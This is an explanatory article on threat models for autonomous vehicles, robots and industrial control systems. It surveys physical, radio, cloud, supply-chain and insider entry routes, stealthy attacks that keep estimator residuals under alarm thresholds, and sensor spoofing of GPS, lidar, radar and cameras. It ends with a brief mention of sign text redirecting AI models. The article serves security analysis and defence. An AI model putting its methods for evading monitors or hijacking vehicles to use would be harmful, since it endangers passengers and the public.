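# Threat models for attacks on autonomous and cyber-physical systems: how attackers get in, what they target and what they can do

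## What a threat model says about a machine that acts in the physical world

In a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, warehouse robot, drone or water treatment plant, computers measure and control a physical process. The glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these systems as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". The security problem comes from the connection between the two, because a false number in a computer can cause a two-tonne car to move.

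Designers cannot protect an autonomous or cyber-physical system against every attack. A heavy truck can wreck any car, for example. They therefore write a threat model, which lists the attacks the system must withstand and the assumptions made about them. The entry method is the route by which an attacker first influences the system, such as a plug, a radio link, a cloud account or a light aimed at a camera. The target is the component whose data, code or behaviour the attacker changes. Attacker capability covers what the attacker knows and what they can read, change, compute and afford. The goal is the result the attacker wants, often a physical one such as a collision or an overflowing tank. An out-of-scope assumption identifies an attack that the designers have decided not to address, whether or not someone else will.

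Published threat models use slightly different headings. *Autonomous Driving Security* (Hoque and Hasan) covers assets, entry points and an attacker model (who attacks, why, and with what abilities), then lists threats and remedies. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) uses only attacker, method and consequence. Vehicle makers then rate each threat for feasibility and harm, and those ratings omit whatever the threat model left out.

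### Entry and target are different things

Suppose an attacker gets in through a car's entertainment system and forges messages to the brakes. The entertainment system is the entry point, and the brake messages are the target. Closing that entry point stops this attacker, but another could still forge brake messages through the diagnostic socket. Authenticating the brake messages stops both attackers, provided neither controls a computer that holds a valid key. A threat model that records only "attack on the brakes" doesn't give a designer enough information to choose between these defences.

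Some published papers merge assets and entry points. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) puts both in a single column of its table of vehicle parts. The row for the in-vehicle network lists an attack that overloads the network, but not how the attacker reached it. Hoque and Hasan list the deep learning model as an entry point, although an attacker can reach it only through a sensor, a computer or the training process.

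*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) deliberately leaves out how the attacker gets in. It assumes the attacker already has full knowledge of the perception model and can alter data between sensors, model and controls, without physical access to the hardware. This is a reasonable way to measure how much damage is possible, but not how likely an attacker is to gain these capabilities. The test platforms also had no special defences, so the results describe a worst case.

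A threat model also needs to list the physical result separately. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) draw each attack as a graph with separate points for the physical attack, the errors it causes inside the system and the consequence on the road. In one case, an attacker makes a fake car appear in the data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The fake car has to appear very close to force hard braking directly, and faking objects within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors. A moving fake car at medium range is more practical, because the prediction software may extend its path into a collision course, which makes the planner brake. Fooling the detector may therefore cause no harm, or may cause harm in a way that a test of the detector alone would miss.

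### From sensors to steering

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, is a useful guide to how such a car is organised internally. Its *Architecture 1.0* has seven parts: sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and vehicle interface.

Sensing collects data from cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation). Localisation combines this data with the map to compute the car's position, to within 2–10 centimetres according to Hoque and Hasan. Perception finds and tracks other road users, predicts their movement and reads traffic lights. Planning picks a route and then a trajectory for the next few seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking commands, and the vehicle interface passes them to the car. The vehicle interface also sends data back to localisation,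 so false data from the car's own network can shift the computed position.

The electronic control units (ECUs) sit beyond the vehicle interface. They are small computers that each run one or more functions, such as braking, and they control the actuators, the motors and valves that turn the wheels or press the brake pads. In many cars the ECUs exchange messages over the CAN bus, a shared network designed without a way to authenticate senders. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) attributes this to computational overhead and limited bandwidth. Any device with access to the bus can read every message on it.

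*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) divides the stack differently, making the merging of sensor data its own layer because corruption there distorts every later decision. The simple sequence of layers is also becoming less accurate as designs change. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a version 2.0 with AI planning next to the rule-based software. Generators propose trajectories and a selector is meant to check them and pick one, though the selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0. Zhang and colleagues assume the older modular layout and exclude end-to-end driving, where one learned model covers most of the chain.

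### The same parts in a plant

Controlling a water tank takes much less machinery, because there is little to perceive and no route to plan. A level sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors. The PLC compares the reading with the set point, or desired level, and commands the pump.

NIST's guide to the security of operational technology, its term for computers that run physical equipment, describes what surrounds the PLC. Operators watch and adjust the process from a screen called the human-machine interface. Engineers program the PLC from an engineering workstation, and a server called a historian stores past data. In a system spread over many sites, such as a pipeline, a control centre polls the sites at intervals (the guide's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and sends them new set points.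 A controller's parameter channel is the path by which it receives new settings while running. An attacker who controls this channel can change the settings without tampering with any sensor reading.

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Engineers used to keep this system physically separate from the ordinary control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate. A threat model for such a plant has to include the possibility that an attacker who breaks into one system can reach the other.

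### The control loop in symbols

Car and tank share one piece of mathematics, which Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, set out for attacks on control systems in general. Time runs in steps numbered k. At each step,

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state, the list of numbers that describes the physical process, and u(k) is the command. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how the command changes it, and C determines which parts of the state the sensors report as the measurement y(k). In real systems, random noise also affects both equations.

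No computer in the loop has the true state. A state estimator keeps a running estimate, written x̂(k). It first predicts the new state from the old estimate and the last command:

x̂pred(k) = A x̂(k−1) + B u(k−1)

It then compares the prediction with what the sensors report. The difference is the residual, and a fraction of it, set by a gain K, corrects the estimate:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂pred(k)

x̂(k) = x̂pred(k) + K r(k)

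The controller computes the command u(k) from the state estimate x̂(k). In the simplest case, u(k) = −L x̂(k), where L is a matrix of feedback gains. A monitor raises an alarm when the size of the residual reaches a threshold τ. The safe set S contains the physical states in which the system does no damage.

| Symbol | Car holding its lane | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| x(k), state | Sideslip, turning rate, heading, distance from lane centre | True water level |
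| u(k), command | Steering command | Pump or valve setting |
| y(k), measurement | Reported turning rate, heading and distance from centre | Level reading |
| x̂(k), estimate | Computed motion and position in the lane | Computed level |
| r(k), residual | Reported minus predicted values | Reading minus predicted level |
| τ, alarm threshold | Largest difference the monitor accepts | The same |
| S, safe set | Within 0.9 m of the lane centre | Between empty and overflowing |

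The car column follows ud din and Ahmed, who simulate a 380 kg vehicle travelling at 20 km/h in steps of one millisecond. Sideslip is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. A robotaxi is far heavier and a normal traffic lane is wider, so the 0.9 m is only a benchmark value.

Ud din and Ahmed set the threshold so that normal driving crosses it 1% of the time. At a thousand steps a second, that is about ten false alarms every second, too many for a car to make an emergency stop at each one. The useful signal is the rate of alarms over a period. They count an attack as undetected if no monitor's alarm rate rises above 3% during the attack.

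Suppose a false signal makes the sensor report the car 0.3 m further left than it is. Once the estimator has absorbed the error, the controller steers right until the reported distance is zero, and the car settles 0.3 m to the right of centre, even though every part has worked as designed. An error of more than 0.9 m would put the car outside its safe set while its reported position was still centred. A sudden jump of that size would produce a large residual and probably an alarm, but an error that grows slowly may not. An attack that keeps the monitored quantity below its threshold is called stealthy. Such an attack can succeed because the safe set is a condition on x(k) and the alarm is a condition on r(k), and the equations don't guarantee an alarm when the car leaves the safe set.

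A threat model needs to distinguish signals as sent from signals as received, and Teixeira and colleagues give each its own symbol. The measurement is y(k) when it leaves the sensor and ỹ(k) when it reaches the controller, while the command is u(k) as sent and ũ(k) as applied. In normal operation each pair matches. A forged message makes the values in a pair differ, whereas a physical attack changes the process directly and can leave both pairs matching. They mention a case that combined the two, in which somebody pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting the level readings.

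### What office security leaves out

Office security mostly protects data by controlling who can read or change it and keeping it available when people need it. A car or an industrial plant needs this protection too, but it isn't enough.

The first gap is that data can be authentic and still false about the world. A digital signature on a measurement shows which sensor sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. In the notation above, it protects the match between y(k) and ỹ(k), but it doesn't show whether y(k) describes x(k). If an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real (spoofing), the resulting false measurement still carries a valid signature. Hoque and Hasan conclude that encryption, authentication and memory protection are not enough for self-driving cars, which act on sensor data without checking it.

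An attack on such a machine can cause physical damage, such as a collision, that restoring a backup does not undo. NIST's guide ranks human safety first in a plant and protection of the process second, whereas an office puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. The guide also rules out any security measure that impairs safety. A login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system, but it is dangerous on a plant console because it can lock out an operator in an emergency.

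These machines also have to meet deadlines. NIST says industrial control loops cycle in anything from milliseconds to minutes, and Zhang and colleagues cite a drone autopilot whose fastest controllers run 400 times a second. ud din and Ahmed's small, slow car travels more than five metres in a second, so the result of a one-second check applies to road the car has already passed. Rebooting a computer suspected of compromise is routine in an office but may not be acceptable while a physical process is running.

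Plant equipment also stays in use for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, according to NIST. Ratasich and colleagues expect autonomous vehicles to operate for decades. Older controllers may lack the memory for encryption, and owners have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install a patch. Assumptions about an attacker's skill and computing power have to hold for the equipment's lifetime or be revised. NIST's guide dates from September 2023, and its revision began in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

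### A record for one driverless taxi

A threat model for a single attack fits on one page. The taxi below is a composite. Its software has Autoware's modular layout, its lane keeping follows the equations above, and its ECUs share a CAN bus. It belongs to a large fleet and has remote staff, like the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The attacker's capability consists of knowledge, access and resources.

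| Item | Driverless taxi, attack on lane keeping |
|---|---|
| Entry | A device that a passenger, alone in the cabin, attaches to the in-vehicle network |
| Target | The reported distance from the lane centre, on its way to the steering controller |
| Knowledge | Public message formats and recordings of normal driving; no design documents |
| Access | Reads all traffic on the bus; changes one signal |
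| Resources | One laptop, one network adapter, time to record ordinary trips |
| Goal | The car leaves its lane before the monitors prompt a response |
| Exclusions | Spoofed or broken sensors, remote staff, cloud accounts, suppliers, stolen keys, other cars in the fleet |

The entry line reflects a risk particular to this business, where strangers sit in the car with no driver watching. Waymo says it designs steering, braking and the computers that determine the car's movements to be isolated from outside communication. If that holds, attackers can't reach this target directly over radio links, but they might still reach it through a wired device in the cabin.

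A different attacker changes nearly every line of the threat model, including the goal. Baut (2026), in *À Londres, des chauffeurs de taxi sont prêts à une guérilla*, reports on a Financial Times investigation in which some London taxi drivers talked of staging minor collisions with robotaxis and blinding their sensors. An attacker who blinds the sensors works from the street, targets the car's perception, and needs no knowledge of its software and reads no data from it. Waymo equips its cars with a second computer designed to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. Stopping is the right response to most faults, but it also helps a taxi driver who wants robotaxis to look useless. The threat model therefore has to list loss of service as the harm for this attacker, because the car may never leave its safe set.

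Remote assistance is a third example. Waymo (2025) describes a service in which the car can request information from a human about a confusing scene while its own software stays in control. The company told US senators in February 2026 that nobody can connect to a car and drive it remotely. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* contrasts this with security experts' view that advisory channels are attack surfaces too. Both can be right, because Waymo's assurance is about remote control of steering and braking, while the experts' objection is that attackers could enter through the guidance channel and target the planner's picture of the scene.

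A threat model's exclusions need as much scrutiny as its other lines. Hoque and Hasan leave out the CAN bus and connected-vehicle links, and Zhang and colleagues leave out network attacks, so a car could satisfy both analyses and still be vulnerable to the passenger in the table. A threat model may also cover an attack without giving it a separate line. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, lists perception outputs among the things to protect but counts attacks on them under inputs and models. In the taxi's record, the last exclusion needs the most attention, because a device in one cabin reaches only one car. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. An attacker who enters through software that all of them share would need a separate record, with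 a much larger number of vehicles under the goal.

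## Breaking in: physical contact, radio links, cloud services and suppliers

An attacker who steals an administrator's password for a fleet's servers could reach thousands of cars without going near one, whereas a passenger who attaches a device in a taxi's cabin may reach only that taxi. For each route, a threat model needs to include how close the attacker has to be, how long the break-in takes, how many machines one success reaches, and what still separates the attacker from a safety function such as braking. Reports of car hacks often omit that last point. A break-in usually gives the attacker control of a computer that plays music, sends data or opens doors, and that computer may have no path to the brakes.

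### Plugs and exposed wiring

Cars sold in the United States since 1996 have a diagnostic socket below the dashboard, which mechanics use to read fault codes. In 2010 Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged a laptop into this socket on a 2009-model car. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* reports that they disabled the brakes, braked individual wheels and stopped the engine, regardless of what the driver did. The socket connects to the car's internal network, so they didn't have to break into another computer first.

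Plugging in a device takes about a minute, but the attacker has to visit each car. Critics replied that anyone who can sit in a car can also cut its brake lines. They are right that both attacks require access to the car, but a hidden device can be triggered at a chosen moment. The team also showed code that erased itself after a crash, whereas a cut brake line leaves evidence.

Some attackers don't have to get into the cabin. In 2023 the engineer Ken Tindell described how thieves reached a Toyota RAV4's CAN wiring from behind a headlight and stole the car with forged messages.

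Few published robot flaws require physical contact. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of reported flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), only 8 of the 1,134 assessed records require someone to touch the hardware, while 897 allow an attack over a network or from nearby. The database probably understates how often physical access would work, because researchers have little reason to report that someone with access to a robot's hardware can rewire it.

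### Short-range radio

In 2011, the same two universities answered the objection that an attacker with physical access to a car could simply cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, broke into a car through mechanics' tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the cellular link. The wireless routes let them control the car from a distance, track it and listen to the cabin. One of the Bluetooth attacks required guessing the pairing code, which took about ten hours on average within range of the car.

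On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, his account of taking over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published the official record of the robot's Bluetooth flaw as *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). It describes an attacker who is nearby but has neither paired with the robot nor obtained any credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth route can give an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot's legs, and that a separate route starts from a neighbouring network. In a car, by contrast, a phone's Bluetooth connection normally ends at the entertainment system, so an attacker would still have to get from there to the brakes.

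Laflamme says each hacked G1 could also pass the attack to the next one in range, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports a similar finding from September 2025, when Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw affecting four Unitree models. The two attacks, eleven months apart, both entered through the Bluetooth service that sets up the robot's Wi-Fi. If such an attack does spread reliably, an attacker who gets close to one robot could take over all the vulnerable robots in a warehouse where they pass each other all day.

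The G1 EDU had no confirmed fix when The Hacker News covered its flaws on 28 August. Four days later, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

Wi-Fi creates the same kind of exposure. Spanish researchers found that anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could open its administration page without logging in. From there an attacker could steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop. The INCIBE advisory quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I. lists no solution.

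Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking*, reports a warning about Bluetooth. Headline figures like this for radio attacks count the cars that may be exposed, but an attacker still has to come within range of each one unless the attack can spread from car to car.

### Cellular links

Attackers can use a cellular link to reach a system from far away. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, over the Sprint mobile network, while a journalist drove it on a highway. They got in through the infotainment system, which runs the car's entertainment and navigation. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, says they took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator, although the steering attack worked only in reverse at low speed.

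Miller and Valasek could change the radio and climate settings from the infotainment computer, but that computer could not send messages on the CAN bus. A separate chip beside it could, so they replaced that chip's software. If the chip had accepted only software signed by the manufacturer, their attack would probably have been limited to the functions the infotainment computer controlled.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install a fix, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). The 2011 study had already shown that an attacker need not touch the car, but it did not name the make tested. The Jeep demonstration ended the assumption that physical contact was necessary in practice, because a manufacturer had to pay for a recall. The research was slow, but once it was finished, the two researchers could attack any vulnerable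 Jeep on the network with little extra work.

### Phone apps and cloud accounts

When an owner unlocks a car from a phone, the app sends the request to the manufacturer's servers, which pass it to the car. An attacker who controls those servers, or can log in to them as the owner, can send the same request. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, attributes the weakness to "some service that, by design, has to be reachable from the internet".

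The mistakes behind these attacks are old and often basic. CERT Coordination Center's *MyCar Controls uses hard-coded credentials* (2019) describes an add-on unit that lets owners unlock and start a car by phone. The unit's app contained an administrator's login that worked in place of any customer's. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how, in November 2024, he and Shubham Shah got into an administration panel covering Subaru's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a surname and ZIP code, or just a number plate, they could have unlocked and started a car and retrieved a year of its movements, accurate to within five metres.

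Shah and Curry (2026), in *Hacking Two Automakers*, describe how in early 2026 they gained control of the servers that handled customer logins at two other manufacturers. They could then create a valid session for any customer account on those servers. If the account had a connected car, they could use whatever the owner's app offered, including door locks and engine start. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, traces the break-in to an unchanged default administrator password.

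By their own account, Shah and Curry tested the complete attack only on US accounts and cars, although the servers had customers in several regions. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that they could open any connected car from either company, across several world regions. That wider reach is a plausible inference from how the servers worked, and a threat model should probably assume it, but no one demonstrated it.

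In July 2026 they examined another large manufacturer. Shah began by looking at which servers his own car's app contacted, which led him to an administration tool. *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*, an iTnews article that appears to cover the same case, describes administrator credentials left in the app and an attack that began with a single number plate.

Attackers can also reach robots through cloud services. Until July 2026, a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. In an abstract for a 2025 talk at CCC, the German hacker association, Shipei Qu and two colleagues describe using a cloud flaw to take over any Unitree G1 robot connected to the internet. An attacker using Bluetooth can gain much the same control of a G1 but has to be within range, while one using the cloud can be thousands of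 kilometres away.

A flaw in a cloud service exposes many machines at once, but the service's owner can also fix it for all of them together. The two manufacturers fixed theirs within about two hours of Shah and Curry's report. The Jeep recall, by contrast, depended on installing new software in each vehicle.

Some cloud failures expose data without affecting how the machine behaves. gHale reports that for several months in 2024, data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars was exposed on the internet, including owners' addresses and precise locations. The cars stayed inside their safe set, so a threat model that covers only physical harm would miss this exposure.

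### What attackers gained in 2026

*A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes a hack of a pickup truck from the Chinese manufacturer BYD. The table lists the truck with the other vehicles and robots. The Shark robot vacuums in the last row are unrelated to it.

| Case | Access needed | Control gained | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed car manufacturers | Internet | Location, door locks, engine start and stop | Tested on US accounts and cars |
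| BYD Shark 6 | Remote | Lights, audio, location, listening to the cabin | One vehicle |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Bluetooth range, no pairing or password | Movement, cameras, speakers | Firmware up to 1.5.2; spread tested on two robots |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Connection to the robot's own Wi-Fi | Movement, cameras, sensor settings, emergency stop | Version 5.5.0 of the controller app |
| Shark robot vacuums | Internet, plus a digital certificate taken from one vacuum | Remote commands and, on some models, live camera and home map | Tested on two vacuums; about 674,000 others gave replies linked to the command feature |

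Attackers who could work from anywhere did not gain more control than those who had to be nearby. They could operate a car's doors, lights and ignition, whereas attackers near a G1 could control its legs. The likely reason is that a car's cloud service accepts only a short list of convenience commands, which doesn't include steering. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) treats limiting that list as a separate job from protecting the login. The two-manufacturer case supports this, because the login failed completely but the limited command list still prevented Shah and Curry from controlling the brakes.

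An unlocked door exposes a private car to theft, and it could let an attacker into the cabin of a driverless taxi, where the diagnostic socket and other wiring may be within reach.

### Software updates and suppliers

A remote update replaces a machine's software, so an attacker who can send one can bypass limits that apply to other remote commands. A report by ohsem.me (2025) describes an audit in which the security company Kaspersky began with the password for a service account, found a contractor's credentials on a server and gained full control of the telematics infrastructure, the systems that exchange data with the cars. The auditors could then load altered software onto the telematics control unit, which connects a car to the mobile network. That gave them access to the CAN bus and, through it, the engine and transmission.

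No one in this audit had to go near a car. The flaws were ordinary, such as weak passwords and logins without two-factor authentication. Ohsem.me describes the resulting danger to critical functions as potential, which is weaker evidence than a Jeep slowing on a highway, but the audit still shows that a cloud break-in can reach more than the door locks.

Manufacturers can sign updates digitally so that a car rejects altered software. The difficulty of forging a signature depends on the strength of the key, but an attacker inside the system that builds the updates doesn't have to forge one, because the manufacturer's own equipment will sign the altered version. The attacker has to wait for the next release, which may take weeks, but can then reach every car that installs it. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles*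 argues that the greatest risk in over-the-air updates lies outside the vehicle, in the systems that build, sign and distribute them.

A flaw at one supplier can affect several brands. Through a flaw in the telematics service of Sirius XM, a US broadcasting company, an attacker could locate, unlock and start Honda, Nissan, Infiniti and Acura cars (Schneier, 2022, *Sirius XM Software Vulnerability*). Shah and Curry's two manufacturers also shared a supplier, ForgeRock, whose software handled their customer logins. SecurityBrief UK describes an incident at a Russian telematics provider in the first quarter of 2026 that affected drivers directly.

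Shared code spreads weaknesses less visibly. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 study of open-source driving software, looks at vulnerable third-party libraries in Apollo, Autoware and openpilot. A library is ready-made code that developers build into their own products. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a library only if the product runs the faulty code and the attacker can send data to it.

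### Insiders

Employees, contractors and mechanics already have access that other attackers have to steal. The number of machines an insider can reach depends on their job. A mechanic with a diagnostic tool handles one car at a time, although a tampered tool could infect every car that comes through the workshop. A support worker with a login for an administration panel like Subaru's could reach cars in several countries within minutes. Someone who can approve software updates could reach the whole fleet, including its safety functions.

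Workshops get less attention than servers. Hedberg, Lundgren and Nohlberg studied cybersecurity awareness among Swedish car mechanics in 2024. In a press release on idw, a research news service, Nohlberg warned of significant risks "that are not being addressed". Nordqvist suggests that fleet operators ask what happens to access when a driver quits, a vehicle changes hands or a supplier's contract ends.

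Insiders also find problems that outsiders miss. The Volkswagen data leak came to light because a whistleblower tipped off a group of ethical hackers.

### What 413 reported flaws can show

Individual cases show what attackers can do, but they are a poor guide to where weaknesses usually lie. In a broader study published in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026, Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology reviewed 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software. They took records from January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and checked them against other sources.

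External applications (the apps and online services around the car) had the largest share of the flaws at 36.2%, according to Öz. Chip systems and embedded software followed at 23.5% and telematics at 14.8%. Nordqvist reports that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*, describes a shift from the car's own computers to connected services, and Basu told gHale that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled from the previous decade. The team also applied the older study's method to the newer records and still found a larger share involving external software, so a change of method doesn't explain the shift.

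These figures count recorded flaws, not hacked cars. A record counts once whether it concerns a single model or a chip inside millions of vehicles. Many flaws also need conditions that an attacker can't easily arrange. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That number is too low as a count of attacks, since some go unnoticed or unreported, but it shows how much the number of recorded flaws can differ from the number of attacks.

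The shares also depend on what people look for and choose to publish. Web researchers have turned to cars in recent years, and they find web flaws. According to gHale's account of the study, chip manufacturers differ in how openly they report problems. Other samples differ considerably. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, collected 1,663 flaws reported between 2018 and September 2024. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, report that the chip-system share in earlier work was nearly 67%, almost three times the share among the 413.

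Commercial counts also differ. In the first quarter of 2026, the security company PCA found that in-vehicle Ethernet, a faster network that is replacing older wiring, was the most common of 14 entry methods, accounting for 25% of the flaws it tracked. *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that PCA counted 345 flaws in the second quarter, 161 of them high severity. That three-month count is more than four-fifths of the Gothenburg total for 33 months. Reporting may have surged since 2024, but the two groups are almost certainly counting different things as well.

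Records of actual attacks are a better guide to likelihood. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* puts the number of publicly reported attacks in 2025 at 494, with about 67% on telematics and cloud systems. This agrees with the Gothenburg finding about where attention has moved. But ransomware made up 44% of the incidents, and criminals can often get a ransom without affecting how any car drives. The figures are therefore useful for deciding where to look for entry points, but not for estimating how often an attacker will reach the brakes.

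### Starting with the attacker already inside

Some studies skip the break-in. A post-compromise threat model assumes that the attacker has already gained access and asks how much damage follows. The chance of harm by a given route has three parts:

P(harm) = P(entry) × P(target | entry) × P(harm | target)

The vertical bar means "given". P(entry) is the chance that an attacker gets in, P(target | entry) is the chance that an attacker who gets in reaches the target, and P(harm | target) is the chance that an attacker who controls the target does damage. A post-compromise study assumes the first two are 1 and examines the third.

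In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain tested attacks on small research vehicles that follow a track with one camera at 1–2 metres per second. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack starting at the five-second mark. Every attack had the same vehicle, track and timing, so the effects can be compared directly. Changing the steering output after the vision model had produced it caused a large, steady deviation and hardly slowed the computer. Delaying or dropping camera frames cut the frame rate sharply but usually changed the steering little. This suggests that a monitor watching only for slow processing would miss altered steering commands, however the attacker got in.

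The same design hides differences in access. An attacker could learn about the vision model through infiltration, from an insider or by copying the model's behaviour, and these methods take very different amounts of work. One of the five attacks uses a projector to cast false lane markings onto the road, so it doesn't require compromising any system. The study can reasonably compare the steering errors from this attack with those from attacks that need control of the vehicle's software, but the errors don't show which attack is more likely.

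Some measured effects also come from how the team carried out the attack. One method of altering the camera image requires many small calculations for each frame, and the researchers ran these on the vehicle's own computer, which slowed it down. An attacker who prepared the changes elsewhere might not cause this slowdown, so a monitor that relies on it could miss the attack.

The best argument for post-compromise research comes from its history. The 2010 laptop study assumed that the attacker already had access, and critics dismissed this as unrealistic. Within a year, researchers at the same universities had found several ways in, so the earlier results on braking also applied to an attacker outside the car. Findings about what a compromise allows tend to hold until the vehicle's design changes, whereas a new discovery may disprove assumptions about what an attacker can't reach.

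That argument holds only when the entry and the damage belong to the same system. Shah and Curry demonstrated a way into two manufacturers' servers, and Nguyen and colleagues measured what false steering commands do to a small research car. Combining the two would describe an attack that nobody has demonstrated, because Shah and Curry could use the servers to operate the door locks and start the engine but not to send steering commands.

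## Attacks through the sensors, with no break-in

An attacker at the roadside can influence how a car steers or brakes without connecting to any of its computers. Cameras, lidar, radar and satellite receivers work by measuring light or radio waves from outside, so they have to accept whatever reaches them. Someone with the right equipment is therefore almost certain to get a false signal into a sensor. The hard part is making that signal cause a particular error in the driving software, and making the error last long enough to change the car's motion.

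### False signals and what it takes to send them

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. A spoofer sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver report a position the attacker has chosen. According to Zhang and colleagues, the counterfeits must match the real signals in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the spoofer first aligns its signals with the real ones, slowly overpowers them and then shifts the reported position a little at a time, which helps keep the residual small.

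Spoofed satellite positions are usually accurate only to within metres, and self-driving cars also use lidar and motion sensors to locate themselves. In 2020 Shen and colleagues overcame these obstacles by waiting for moments when a simulated car relied more on the satellite position than on its other sensors, and they sent it off the road.

A lidar spoofer fires laser pulses timed to arrive when the sensor would receive echoes of its own pulses, so the lidar records points on an object that isn't there. Pulses can also mask real echoes and make an object disappear from the lidar's data. Nearby objects are harder to fake because a real one would return a dense cloud of points. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each one a recognisable fingerprint, which makes their echoes harder to fake.

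Automotive radar sends out chirps, short signals whose frequency changes in a set pattern. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can listen to several chirps, estimate their length and slope, and predict the next ones. To hide a real object, the attacker has to send a signal strong enough to saturate the radar.

Many cameras read an image row by row, so a flickering laser can leave a coloured stripe across the traffic light in the image and make a red light look green. Sound can also blur a camera's image by shaking the mechanism that stabilises it. Shaking accelerometers and gyroscopes with sound makes them register motion that isn't happening.

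| Attack | Position | Timing | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite jamming | Within radio range | Transmitter only has to stay on | Noise transmitter |
| Satellite spoofing | Within radio range as the car moves | Matches the real signals | Software-defined radio |
| Lidar spoofing | Clear line of sight, narrow angle | In step with the sensor's pulses | Laser with steering mirrors |
| Radar spoofing | Close enough for a strong signal | In step with the chirps | Radar transmitter |
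| Light aimed at a camera | Line of sight to the lens | Matches the row-by-row readout, for stripes | Laser, strong lamp or infrared source |
| Sound against motion sensors | Very close and well aligned | Matches the sensor's resonant frequency | Directional speaker |
| Altered sign or road marking | In view at the distances that matter | None once in place | Often only a printer |

Together, the conditions in the table can be hard to meet when the target is a moving car. An attacker spoofing a lidar has to keep a beam on a small sensor that may be travelling at 15 metres a second, whereas someone who alters a sign can leave before the car arrives.

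### Altered signs and road markings

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern calculated to make a vision model fail. A sticker can make a model miss a stop sign, and a poster can make it detect a sign that isn't there. Wording on a sign can also redirect an AI model that reads text, but this attacks a different component.

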